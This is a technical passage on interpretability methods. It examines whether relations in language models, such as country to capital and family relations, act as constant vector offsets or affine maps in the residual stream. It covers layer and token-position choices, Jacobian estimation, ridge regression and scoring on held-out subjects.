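A translation is then possible only if the object vectors for the two words differ in exactly the opposite direction from their subject vectors. For the months, the object vectors would have to form a copy of the subject vectors' circle, rotated by one month.

A single vector can nevertheless make a model produce opposites. Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, then summed the averages into what they call a function vector. When they added the antonym vector to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 9, at the end of prompts such as 'The word "x", means', the model gave a correct antonym 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%. The vector for "next item" made the model continue from Sunday to Monday and from December to January.

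These results are consistent with the algebra because the later layers transform the sum of the activation and the added vector, and that transformation can be nonlinear. Todd and colleagues found almost no effect when they added function vectors in the late layers, where little computation remains. A steering experiment with one vector per relation therefore does not test whether o − s is constant.

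### Distances between subjects

A constant offset can fail to represent even a one-to-one relation without cycles. Adding the same vector to every subject preserves the distances and directions between them, so the objects must have the same arrangement as the subjects. If numbers lay at equal intervals along a line, a constant offset would represent "add 3" but not "double", which doubles every distance. An affine map with a factor of 2 along the line would represent "double".

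In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this for water and temperature. They constructed vectors for 18 expressions such as "icy water" and "boiling water", and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. They then compared the differences between vectors in one group with the corresponding differences in the other. For example, the step from icy to boiling water corresponds to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. Under a translation, corresponding steps would be identical and have a cosine similarity of 1. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean cosine similarity was 0.07.

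The two groups shared some structure. Cowley and colleagues computed how similar each step was to every other step in its own group and ranked these similarities. The rankings for water and temperature had a correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels. A translation or a rotation would give a correlation of 1. The result is therefore evidence against a translation but is compatible with an approximate rotation, although they did not fit a rotation to the data. They also scaled every vector to length 1, which would somewhat distort a translation even if the original vectors followed it.

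### Eight family relations in small transformers

In *Bilinear Relational Structure Fixes Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested translations on relations for which they knew every pair. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, linked by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. They then trained transformers from scratch on sentences stating these facts. Each transformer had 12 layers, vectors of length 896 and about 206 million parameters.

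For half the families, the training text contained all 36 facts. For the other half, the text left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which a model could infer from the rest. If B is A's husband and C is B's son, for example, then B is C's father. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With little weight decay, the models failed on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models still failed and others answered almost perfectly.

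The researchers then fitted three probes to each of two groups, one that answered fewer than 40% of the missing facts correctly and one that answered more than 98%. They fitted the probes on 125 families and tested them on 125 others.

The translational probe adds an average offset to the subject vector. The offset is measured between the vectors at the ends of the two names, both from the same layer. The linear probe is the LRE of Hernandez and colleagues, estimated from ten examples, and it takes the object vector from the last layer. The bilinear probe scores each candidate object as sᵀMo, where Kim and colleagues fitted the matrix M to score true facts 1 and false ones 0.

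Each relation has only three possible objects in a family, so a probe that uses the family and the relation but not the subject would be right a third of the time. In the models that generalized, the bilinear probe's average accuracy over the eight relations peaked above 95% in the middle layers, while the linear and translational probes stayed near or below one third.

In the models that generalized, translational accuracy was high for husband and wife and near zero for the other six relations. Perfect scores on husband and wife alone would bring the average across all eight to only 25%.

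Four of the six failures occur because different subjects share an object. In each family, the relations son, daughter, father and mother each have six facts but only three different objects. For example, both parents have the same son, so a constant offset would give both parents the same vector.

It does not account for brother and sister. In the family that Kim and colleagues print in full, Katrina's brother is Henry, Vanessa's is Kyle and Sandy's is Zachary, so brother has three subjects and three different objects, exactly like husband. The two relations don't conflict either. Katrina's husband and brother are different people, so the offsets for husband and brother must differ, but each can still be constant.

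Kim and colleagues attribute the success with husband and wife to symmetry. But "husband" is not strictly symmetric, because its inverse is "wife", just as "brother" and "sister" are inverses in these families. On this reading of their data, which they do not offer themselves, a one-to-one relation may or may not have a constant offset. The evidence comes from small models trained on artificial text. In pretrained models, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found additive updates only in one-to-one tasks.

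A matrix may still connect subjects with objects when the linear probe fails. The bilinear score sᵀMo equals (Mᵀs)·o, so the bilinear probe also multiplies the subject vector by a matrix, then ranks the objects by their inner product with the result. It differs from the linear probe in how the researchers obtained the matrix and in which layer the object vectors came from. It can also give several objects of one subject the same high score, which a map that returns a single object vector cannot.

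### A checklist for a list of pairs

1. Count the objects of each subject. If any subject has more than one object vector, neither a translation nor an affine map fits exactly.
2. Count the subjects of each object. If two subjects share an object vector, a translation would need them to be identical, and an affine map has to erase the difference between them. Sun and colleagues call a relation one-to-one if both counts average less than 1.5, but such an average can hide many shared objects, so report how many pairs are affected.
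3. Look up each object in the list of subjects and follow the chain, adding true pairs that the list omits. If the chain returns to its start and each item has one vector in both roles, v must be zero.
4. If the relation passes, compare s − s' with o − o' in the model. Equal distances are not enough, because a rotation preserves them too.

The relation between countries and their capitals is nearly one-to-one. South Africa has three capitals and Singapore is its own capital, so a tester should exclude both and report the exclusion. A constant offset is possible for the remaining pairs, and the comparison in step 4 is needed to determine whether the map reduces to one.

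*Country to official language.* Switzerland fails step 1 because it has several official languages, and Spain and Mexico fail step 2 because they share Spanish. Keeping one language per country removes the first problem and makes an affine map possible, but no constant offset can be exact for both Spain and Mexico. Restricting the list to languages that are official in only one country, such as Icelandic, would remove the second problem, but the result would then apply only to those countries.

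The relation from a month to the next month passes steps 1 and 2 because each month has one successor and one predecessor. It fails step 3 because the chain returns to January after twelve months, which rules out a translation but not a rotation. A list that stopped at November → December would have passed because it omits the return to January.

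## Choosing which layers and token positions to compare

Whether W is close to the identity depends on the layers and token positions at which one reads s and o. For the same model and relation, W can be close to I between two layers at one token position but far from I between two positions. A finding that a relation is or is not a translation therefore means little without knowing which vectors the researchers subtracted.

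### Three designs

Hernandez and colleagues use a cross-position design. In "The capital of France is", they read s at "France" in a middle layer and o at "is" after the final layer. A same-position design reads both vectors at "is", s before one or more layers add their updates and o afterwards. A two-context design reads both vectors at the same layer but in separate texts, one containing "France" and the other "Paris". The word vectors of Mikolov and colleagues are the limiting case with no context.

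| Design | Subject vector s | Object vector o | Link from s to o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-position | "France", middle layer | "is", final layer | Attention and the layers around it |
| Same-position | "is", before an update | "is", after the update | The residual stream plus the update |
| Two-context | "France" in one text | "Paris" in another text, same layer | None |

In the two-context design, changing the vector for France in one text cannot affect the vector for Paris in the other. The Jacobian of o with respect to s is therefore zero, so W has to be fitted to pairs of s and o, for example by regression. If the fitted W is near the identity, the capital vectors at that layer are arranged roughly like the country vectors, shifted by a constant offset. The model may not use this arrangement when it names a capital.

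### Where the identity comes from

At a single position, an attention or feed-forward block takes the residual stream x and returns x + g(x). Its Jacobian is I + G, where G is the Jacobian of g. For n blocks in a row, the Jacobians multiply:

(I + Gₙ) ⋯ (I + G₂)(I + G₁) = I + (G₁ + G₂ + ⋯ + Gₙ) + products of two or more G's.

So W − I comes entirely from the blocks, and the offset o − s is the sum of the vectors they add. This offset is constant across subjects if W − I maps the difference between any two subject vectors to zero. The blocks' output may depend strongly on other things, such as which relation the prompt mentions, as long as the total is the same for France as for Japan.

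The identity term exists because the model adds x back with a coefficient of exactly 1. *Transformers without Tears* (2019) considers layers that multiply x by a factor λ instead. With λ = 0.9, the identity term would shrink to 0.9³² I, or about 0.03I, after 32 layers. The original transformer also normalized the stream after each addition, which puts a normalization step on the path from s to o. The argument applies to models that normalize only the input to each block, as GPT-2 and most later language models do.

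Now suppose s is at position j and o is at a later position i. Let hⱼ be the vector at position j and M the learned matrix of one attention head. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) splits the effect of changing hⱼ into two parts. In the value pathway, the change is multiplied by M and scaled by the attention weight Aᵢⱼ, which contributes AᵢⱼM to the Jacobian. In the score pathway, the change alters the attention weights. The residual term hᵢ does not depend on hⱼ, so it contributes nothing to the Jacobian.

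*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) gives the Jacobian of an attention block in which every position attends equally to all n positions. Identity matrices appear only in the Jacobian's diagonal blocks, which link each position to itself. Every other block is the value matrix divided by n, times the Jacobian of the normalization.

Adding more layers does not create an identity term between positions. Every route from "France" to "is" passes through at least one attention head, so every term in the Jacobian includes an attention factor. For W to act as the identity on subject differences, the heads would have to copy these differences with a total strength of exactly 1, and the other layers would have to leave the copy unchanged. Training could produce this, but nothing in the architecture makes it especially likely. If the heads copied the differences at half strength,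 W would act on them like 0.5I, for which ρ is 1.

Research on attention heads suggests a different picture of the cross-position map. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several kinds of head add to the vector at the last position. Subject heads attend to the subject and extract its attributes, including ones irrelevant to the prompt. Relation heads attend mostly to the words that state the relation, and Ferrando and colleagues note that they promote attributes without depending causally on the subject. In an affine map, the subject heads' output would go into Ws, and the relation heads' output would go into b because it is the same for every subject. An affine map can fit the combined output well even when W is far from the identity.

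Measured Jacobians are consistent with the difference between comparing layers at one position and comparing them across two. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) computed the squared norm of the Jacobian from each position at each layer of Qwen3-8B to each position at the final layer. Many of the largest values linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour, especially in later layers. Other large values belonged to a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The identity term accounts for part of the same-position values, since it adds to the norm even when the layers contribute nothing.

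Averaging Jacobians over prompts can make W look closer to the identity than it is, because the identity term is the same in every prompt while corrections that differ between prompts partly cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) derives a bound on how much averaging shrinks such context-specific responses. It also shows that the singular values of averaged Jacobians differ markedly from those of individual ones in four open models. Anyone reporting a near-identity W in a same-position design should therefore also report (W − I)(s − s') for individual prompts.

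### What normalization does to scale

Layer normalization discards a vector's length because it maps every input onto a fixed ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains.

In a single block, the update g depends only on the normalized x. When the input and output are at the same position, doubling x therefore changes the result from x + g(x) to 2x + g(x), so the Jacobian maps x to itself. When they are at different positions, x is not added to the output directly, so the Jacobian maps the subject vector to zero. Over several layers, neither result is exact, because the updates added in between do not double when x does.

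Normalization also weakens the corrections in later layers. A given change turns a longer vector less, so the normalization's Jacobian shrinks as the residual stream grows. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that the variance of the stream grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, while the variance of each block's output stays constant. If the initial embedding is negligible, vectors after layer 32 are about twice as long as those after layer 8. Blocks near the output change the stream relatively little, and Ostrow and colleagues note that the Jacobian there is increasingly aligned with the identity.

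It is therefore easy to get a near-identity W by comparing two neighbouring late layers, whether or not those layers have anything to do with capitals. A better test also requires that adding the offset v changes the decoded token from "France" to "Paris", and that it does better than adding nothing.

Normalizing the vectors before comparing them can also hide a constant offset. Suppose the subjects are (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the true offset is (0, 4), which makes the objects (3, 4) and (0, 8). If we scale all four vectors to length 1, the first offset becomes (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8) and the second becomes zero. Anyone testing for a constant offset in the residual stream should subtract the unnormalized vectors.

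### From country to capital at one position

The main evidence for constant offsets in a same-position design comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). They studied six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). The three main tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalizing a colour word, and putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained one solved example followed by a new question.

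Merullo and colleagues decoded the residual stream at the last position after every layer. When they prompted GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, for the capital of Poland, the early layers decoded to nonsense, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, and it was "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. They call the "Poland" stage argument formation, by analogy with the argument x of a function get_capital(x), and the switch to the answer function application. On average, the rank of the country's name rose and then fell as the capital's rank rose, so the two curves formed an X. The pattern appeared across models and tasks, and was clearer in larger models.

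The pattern disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, GPT-2 Medium went straight to "Warsaw" at layer 16. Removing feed-forward blocks also did much less harm in such cases. On the colour task, removing 24 of these blocks lowered BLOOM's accuracy by 17% when it only had to copy the word from the prompt, but by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalize the word on its own. So the feed-forward blocks seem to matter most when the model has to recall or transform something.

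Next, they tested whether the feed-forward update was specific to Poland. They stored the vector that the feed-forward block at layer 19 had added when "Poland" turned into "Warsaw". They then ran the model on a repeating string of unrelated words, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", and replaced the outputs of the feed-forward blocks from about layer 18 to the end with the stored vector. The string contains no hint about capitals and normally leads the model to predict "China", but with the replacement the top prediction became "Beijing". They did the same for the other two tasks, again taking each vector from a single ordinary prompt.

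| Task | Target became the top token | Typical rank of the target, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 10th → 3rd |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | 5th → not stated |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | 7th → 3rd (regular verbs), 6th → 3rd (irregular verbs) |

The vector for capital cities, which came from a country, also moved the capitals of US states from about 17th to 4th place in the model's ranking. Subtracting the vector for capitalization made the model favour lower case.

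This comes closer to testing a translation than the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, because all the later layers could transform those vectors. Here, the feed-forward blocks no longer responded to the country, and only the attention blocks and the final normalization could still process China differently from Poland. The result shows that one vector can move many countries towards their own capitals.

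Merullo and colleagues did not compare the model's own updates with each other, so their result does not show that the updates are the same for every country. A target can also reach third place with an offset that is only roughly right. For capitals, the vector most often failed by having no real effect, which happened for 37% of countries and 20% of US states. Usually the country's name stayed ranked first, but sometimes an unrelated city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. The researchers suspect that the model only weakly associated some of the rarer countries with their capitals.

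Replacing the output of only one feed-forward block raised the target's rank but did not bring it to the top. The gain was about the same for any single layer from 18 onwards, which suggests that several layers add similar vectors. If so, comparing the same position across one layer would capture only part of the offset. The vector for capitalization also worked less well when the capitalized word was split into several tokens, as "Purple" is.

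In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalization but only very weakly for capital cities, and it was also weaker for the past tense. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that they may have replaced the wrong layers, since they had chosen the layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand. If they replaced the wrong layers, the result for capital cities is an underestimate. But until someone rules out the first explanation, only one small model supports the strong version of the finding.

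They also decoded GPT-2 Medium's layers on six other tasks. In the three that were not one-to-one (animal to category, person to nationality and country to language), the subject never became prominent before the answer. The model answered over 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why the pattern was absent. The subject did become prominent first in two one-to-one tasks, adding "un-" to an adjective and forming the third person of a verb, although the model's accuracy was only 12% and 22%. In the third one-to-one task, forming noun plurals, this happened only some of the time.

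This fits the algebra of shared objects, but the evidence is indirect. These six tasks tested only whether the subject appears before the object, not whether a stored vector works for new subjects. The model could handle many-to-one relations by extracting the answer at the subject's position and then moving it to the last position, which would then never contain the subject.

### What the feed-forward block adds

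In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked more closely at the same step. They used 15 countries and 15 prompt templates without solved examples, mainly on GPT-2 Small, whose 12 layers are numbered from 0. Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, moved the country's name to the last position. The layer 9 head's matrix also mapped some countries directly to their capitals, so the head applied part of the relation while moving information between positions.

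The capital's score overtook the country's at the feed-forward block of layer 10. The block's output decoded to neither word and was almost orthogonal to the output directions of both, with cosines of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital. Adding it still reversed their order, because the order depends on the difference between the two scores. An update can therefore affect which word ranks higher even if decoding the update alone doesn't produce the capital.

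To separate the part of the update that does not depend on the country, Lv and colleagues fitted each feed-forward output with a regression:

update = b + (a number for each head) × (that head's output) + (another number) × (the incoming stream).

The same b and numbers were used for all prompts. In the plane spanned by the output directions of the country and the capital, b had a cosine of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital, compared with 0.361 for the full update. At layer 27 of GPT-2 Large, b's cosine was 0.821.

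A large part of the change from country to capital thus seems to come from a vector that all countries share. But the cosine covers only two of the 768 dimensions, so it doesn't measure how closely b matches the rest of the offset. The regression also could only model the block as rescaling whole vectors and adding a constant, so it could not have found a more complicated matrix. It still fit fairly well. Replacing the real outputs with the fitted ones barely changed the average score of the correct capital, which was 13.15 with one set of outputs and 13.08 with the other.

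A feed-forward network can also produce an answer without a shared offset. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer in which each subject's embedding already contains all its answers. The embedding for France, for example, would hold Paris in one block of coordinates and French in another. The feed-forward network uses the relation in the prompt to select the right block. Its output contains Paris for France and Rome for Italy, so the update varies with the subject even though the residual stream supplies an identity term.

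The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial facts, and these learned something similar. When the researchers froze the feed-forward network and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the network selected the right answers for an entirely new set of facts. A same-position design therefore makes a constant offset possible, but we still have to measure whether the model uses one.

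### Removing the relation from the prompt

In a cross-position design, the layer from which one reads s has a large effect. For the relation between athletes and their sports in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that the affine map was faithful when they took s from layers 7 to 17, but faithfulness collapsed at later layers. They then removed the words that stated the relation, so the examples in the prompt read "LeBron James basketball" instead of "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball", and the prompt ended with a new name, such as "Lionel Messi". This made the subject's last token the position at which the model predicts the sport, and faithfulness then kept improving in the later layers.

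They hypothesize that the vector at the subject's position holds information about the athlete in early layers and is used to predict the next word in later ones. When the relation text follows "Lionel Messi", the next word is "plays", so information about the sport is no longer useful at that position. Without that text, the next word is the sport itself.

The architecture suggests another reason for at least part of the contrast. If we take s after the last layer at the athlete's position, no attention remains to carry it to another position, so the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to s is zero and the map gives the same output for every athlete. If the model makes its prediction at the athlete's own position, s after the last layer is o, so W = I, b = 0 and faithfulness is automatically 100%. Some collapse in the first case and some improvement in the second would therefore occur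 even if the vector never switched roles.

In support of this, Hernandez and colleagues also found that replacing one subject's vector with another's was less effective at changing the prediction in late layers. They suggest that by then attention has already passed information about the original subject to later positions. If so, a late s has little influence on o, whatever it contains.

The test did not measure whether W approached the identity or whether the offset was constant, but it does show that moving the subject to the position of the prediction can reverse how faithfulness changes with depth. Hernandez and colleagues fitted their translation baseline between positions, where there is no identity term, so its poor performance there does not contradict Merullo and colleagues.

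### Matching the design to the question

The cross-position design is the right way to test whether a simple formula can replace the model's whole computation from the subject to its answer. A translation that fails this test is a poor shortcut, but the model may still add a constant vector at a later step. Testing for that requires the same-position design, with s read after the country has reached the last position and o read after the capital has replaced it.

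The two-context design suits the question of whether the model arranges countries and capitals in parallel. But if the two texts use different wording, the wording may add a roughly constant vector to every offset. One way to check is to swap the two wordings and see how much of v remains.

Even with the right design, comparing the wrong layers can hide a true offset. Subtracting a vector at one layer from a vector at another assumes that both layers represent the same content along the same directions. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) points out that the logit lens, which decodes intermediate layers with the final unembedding matrix, relies on the same assumption. *U-Space* (2026) describes the logit lens as treating all the layers between the decoded layer and the output as the identity. According to Yan and colleagues, this works near the output but often fails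 in earlier layers.

Suppose that reading both the country and the capital at layer 8 gives exactly o = s + v, but we read the capital at layer 32 instead. If all vectors are twice as long at layer 32, the measured offset is 2(s + v) − s = s + 2v, which varies with the country, and ρ is 0.25. If the vectors at layer 32 are instead rotated by 60 degrees, ρ is 1 and the translation looks useless.

In the same-position design, reading s too early causes a similar problem. Before attention has moved information about the country to the last position, the vectors there are nearly the same for every country. The differences between capitals are therefore many times larger than the differences between subjects, and ρ is close to 1 even if a later layer adds the same vector for every country. In the cross-position design, the problem comes from reading s too late, because W approaches zero and ρ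 grows without limit as the influence of s on o disappears.

Reading o too late can also add changes that have nothing to do with the relation. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer of GPT-2 Small makes the correct capital less likely. Its attention heads bring in frequent tokens such as "and", and its feed-forward block pushes the residual stream away from the answer and towards an average token. Suppressing both effects raised the capital's probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. Merullo and colleagues tracked the answer's rank, which can stay the same while its probability falls, and described the final layers as leaving the answer alone.

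How far a same-position map departs from the identity depends on the vectors used to test it. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained affine maps from the layers of GPT-2 Small to its output on general text. The difference between the learned matrix and the identity was spread over many directions, and its best 64-dimensional approximation captured only 59% of its squared size. But a matrix trained to differ from the identity in at most 64 dimensions predicted the model's output almost as well as the unrestricted matrix at the final layer. Much of the departure from the identity therefore made little difference to the predictions.

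For a single relation, a tester can compute ρ for every pair of layers in the chosen design and report the whole grid. An offset that the model uses should appear across a range of layers, from when the subject is present until the object has replaced it.

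## Fitting both maps and comparing them fairly

A fair comparison uses the same subjects, prompts and layers to fit the translation and the affine map, and scores both on held-out subjects. The translation is easy to fit because its offset is an average of differences, so most of the difficulty is in estimating W.

### Estimating W and b from eight prompts

Hernandez and colleagues start from n = 8 pairs of one relation. For each pair in turn, they write a prompt that gives the other seven pairs as solved examples and ends with the remaining subject. For capitals, that means seven lines such as "The capital of Italy is Rome" and then "The capital of France is". They read sᵢ and the output F(sᵢ) as in the cross-position design and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ of F at sᵢ. Averaging over the eight prompts gives

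W = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ

b = (1/n) Σ (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

The solved examples make the model more likely to continue with a capital city than with some other sensible word. Hernandez and colleagues scored only subjects for which the model names the right object, which GPT-J did for 4,652 of their 9,696 factual pairs. They repeated the estimate 24 times with different sets of eight examples, the most that fitted on one of their graphics cards. For most relations, the scores levelled off after about five examples. The wording of the prompt made little difference to faithfulness, which stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four versions of the question about capitals.

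Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass through the model for each of the d output coordinates, or 4,096 passes per prompt in GPT-J. Comparing W with the identity on a set of subjects requires only the products of W with the subjects' vectors. Rohweder and colleagues compute each product Jᵢs by differentiating twice, which takes the same small number of passes for any d. With eight prompts and 24 countries, they need 192 products instead of 32,768 backward passes. The usual fast attention code does not support second derivatives, so they had to switch to a slower version.

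### The averaged Jacobian is too small

Hernandez and colleagues checked W by comparing the change it predicts between two subjects with the real change in the model's output. Let u be the unit vector that points from F(s₁) to F(s₂). If W has the right slope, the ratio

‖F(s₂) − F(s₁)‖ / uᵀW(s₂ − s₁)

is 1. In GPT-J it averaged 2.5 for athlete to sport, 3.1 for object to category, 4.2 for country to capital and 4.3 for name to birthplace. For capitals, the averaged Jacobian thus accounts for less than a quarter of the real change.

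To make up for this, they multiply W by the factor β:

F(s) ≈ βWs + b.

The table shows the mean faithfulness over all their relations in GPT-J.

| β | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Since β = 0 gives the constant output b, the rise from 0.17 to 0.59 is what the subject vector contributes.

The constant b is not the model's average output, however. It differs from that average by the mean of Jᵢsᵢ, so changing β in this formula also moves the centre of the predictions. Rohweder and colleagues avoid this by subtracting βJᵢsᵢ instead of Jᵢsᵢ when they compute b. Their map is the average over i of

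F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ).

Here β = 0 gives exactly the average output over the eight prompts. This version is better for comparison with a translation, because the slope and the centre no longer depend on each other.

The slope problem makes it risky to compare a raw averaged Jacobian with the identity. If the relation is a perfect translation but the Jacobian understates the slope by a factor of 4.2 in every direction, then W looks like 0.24I, and ρ, the share of object variance that a translation misses, is about 10. The translation would seem to fit far worse than a constant output. Conversely, if the averaged Jacobian equaled I with the same understatement, the real map would stretch subject differences by 4.2, and a translation would miss 58% of the object variance.

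Multiplying by the best β does not solve this, because β does not estimate the slope. Faithfulness depends only on which token scores highest, so quite different values of β give about the same faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues chose 2.25, which is lower than all four of their measured ratios, because faithfulness agreed best with the success of their edits at that value. Xia and Kalita used a β of 7 for the same model on a set of word analogies.

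It is safer to take the scale from the model's actual outputs. With s̄ and ō as the mean subject and object vectors of the training pairs, the least-squares multiplier is

β* = Σ (oᵢ − ō)·W(sᵢ − s̄) / Σ ‖W(sᵢ − s̄)‖²

and β*W is the matrix to compare with I. This corrects an overall factor, but not an underestimate that varies with direction. Another check needs no scale at all: the cosine between W(s − s') and s − s' is 1 for every pair of subjects if W merely lengthens or shortens their differences. Low cosines count against both a plain and a scaled translation.

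The Jacobian estimate can also fail when a good linear map exists. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities that a model gives to a short list of answers. They measured agreement with the model's own answers by F1, which is at most 1. When the question was the tense of a sentence, the probe scored 0.95 on Gemma-2-2B and the Jacobian map scored 0.48. When the question was whether a statement is true, the probe scored 0.90 and the Jacobian map 0.92. The two methods used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap on tense. Still, a low score for the Jacobian map is weak evidence that no affine map fits. The probe cannot replace the Jacobian map in a test for a constant offset, because it returns probabilities and not an object vector from which one could subtract s.

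### Regression with fewer pairs than dimensions

Another way to estimate W and b is to regress object vectors on subject vectors. This needs no derivatives, and it is the only option when s and o come from separate texts. But with fewer than d + 1 pairs, many choices of W and b usually reproduce every training object exactly, and this would be true even if the capitals were shuffled among the countries. A perfect fit to the training pairs is therefore not evidence that the map captures the relation, and W depends on the fitting rule.

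Two invented countries at (6, 2) and (2, 2) have capitals at (7, 6) and (3, 6). The countries differ only in their first coordinate, so the pairs don't determine what W does to the second. The usual rule picks the W with the smallest entries, which is diag(1, 0), with b = (1, 6). Someone who inspected this solution would conclude that W erases a direction and is far from the identity. But a translation, W = I with b = (1, 4), also fits both pairs perfectly.

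Ridge regression, the standard method when data are short, has the same bias. It minimizes

Σ ‖oᵢ − Wsᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The larger λ is, the closer W gets to zero, and the map approaches the constant output ō. If the null hypothesis is a translation, the penalty should be λ‖W − I‖² instead. A large λ then gives the translation s + v, with v the mean of o − s, and W departs from I only where this improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. No special software is needed. Since

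o − Ws − b = (o − s) − (W − I)s − b,

one can run an ordinary ridge regression of the offsets on the subject vectors and add I to the matrix it returns.

Whether ridge regression shrinks W toward zero or toward I can determine whether the map appears to reduce to a constant offset. Suppose the relation is exactly a translation, and the n training subjects have variance σ² along some direction. Ridge toward zero estimates the slope in that direction as σ²/(σ² + λ/n), although the true slope is 1. If σ² = λ/n, the estimate is 0.5, and ρ reaches 1 when W = 0.5I. Ridge toward I gives the correct slope for any λ.

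The bias reverses when the relation really has a constant output. Ridge toward I then estimates a slope of 0.5 when the true slope is 0. So a W near the identity is not evidence of a translation if the penalty pulled it there. It is best to fit both versions, choose λ for each on separate subjects, and check whether they predict new objects equally well. If s and o come from layers with different scales, the penalty can pull W toward cI instead, with c taken from the scaled translation.

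*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of fitting affine maps for 28 relations in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, always with fewer training pairs than dimensions. Ridge regression toward zero reduced the squared error on new objects by 62% to 84% compared with the smallest W that fits the training pairs best. But the two methods ranked the relations by faithfulness in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher, so a plausible ranking doesn't show that W is well estimated.

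### Five maps on the same subjects

The translation and the affine map need three simpler or intermediate maps beside them.

| Map | Prediction for s | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | s | 0 |
| Constant output | ō | d |
| Translation | s + v, with v the mean of o − s | d |
| Scaled translation | cs + ō − cs̄ | d + 1 |
| Affine | Ws + b | d² + d |

The most informative comparison is between the constant output and the translation. Both have d numbers to fit, so neither is more flexible, and they differ only in whether the prediction keeps the subject vector. Fitting either one by averaging over n training subjects multiplies its expected squared error on new subjects by 1 + 1/n, a 12.5% increase for eight subjects, so the ratio of the two errors stays the same. If the scaled translation has a lower error than the plain one, the improvement comes from scaling. An affine map with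 a lower error than the scaled translation must also change the directions of subject differences, or stretch some of them more than others.

As shown earlier, the b of the affine fit can't replace v. In a regression, b is ō − Ws̄ and v is ō − s̄, so using b instead of v shifts every prediction by (I − W)s̄. Xia and Kalita tested both s + b, which they call Bias, and s + v, which they call Translation. The two maps performed similarly, and b and v pointed in similar directions. This could happen even if W were far from the identity. If s̄ and Ws̄ are short compared with ō, both b and v lie close to ō, whatever W does to the differences between subjects.

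A common control is to refit the map after shuffling the data. Valer and colleagues do this for their probe by permuting the subject vectors, which shows what it can achieve when there is no relation to learn. This control is useless for a translation, because v is the mean of o − s, which equals ō − s̄ however the countries and capitals are paired. Shuffling the training pairs therefore leaves v unchanged, and only the scoring can show whether s + v lands near the right capital or merely among the capitals.

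### Scoring on held-out subjects

The subjects should be split into three groups: one to fit the maps, one to choose settings such as the layer, β and λ, and one to score the result. Rohweder and colleagues chose among 36 combinations of layer and β using the same subjects on which they report faithfulness, so they warn that their figures are in-sample.

In a one-to-one relation, every held-out subject has an object that the maps were not fitted to. In other relations, all subjects that share an object should go into the same group, or a map can succeed by returning an object from the training data. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, instead make sure that every object occurs in training. They want a direction for each object, such as "located in France", so they have to leave out one-to-one relations, which are the ones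 that a test for a constant offset needs.

**Variance explained.** The first score compares the predicted object vectors ô with the real ones:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖o − ô‖² / Σ ‖o − ō‖²

The sums run over the held-out subjects, and ō comes from the training subjects. A constant output scores 0, a perfect map scores 1, and a map that does worse than the constant output scores below 0. If the relation is exactly affine, a translation scores about 1 − ρ.

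Lu and colleagues use a different score, the gain in cosine similarity over leaving s unchanged: cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o). A map scores higher for getting the general direction of the objects right. If all capital vectors share a large common component, their mean makes a small angle with each of them, so a map that always outputs this mean scores well even though its output is the same for Paris and Rome.

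The second score, **faithfulness**, is measured on the decoded predictions and has two definitions in the literature. Hernandez and colleagues count how often the prediction matches the model's own top token, while *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often it matches the correct object. The two definitions give the same score when the test includes only subjects that the model answers correctly.

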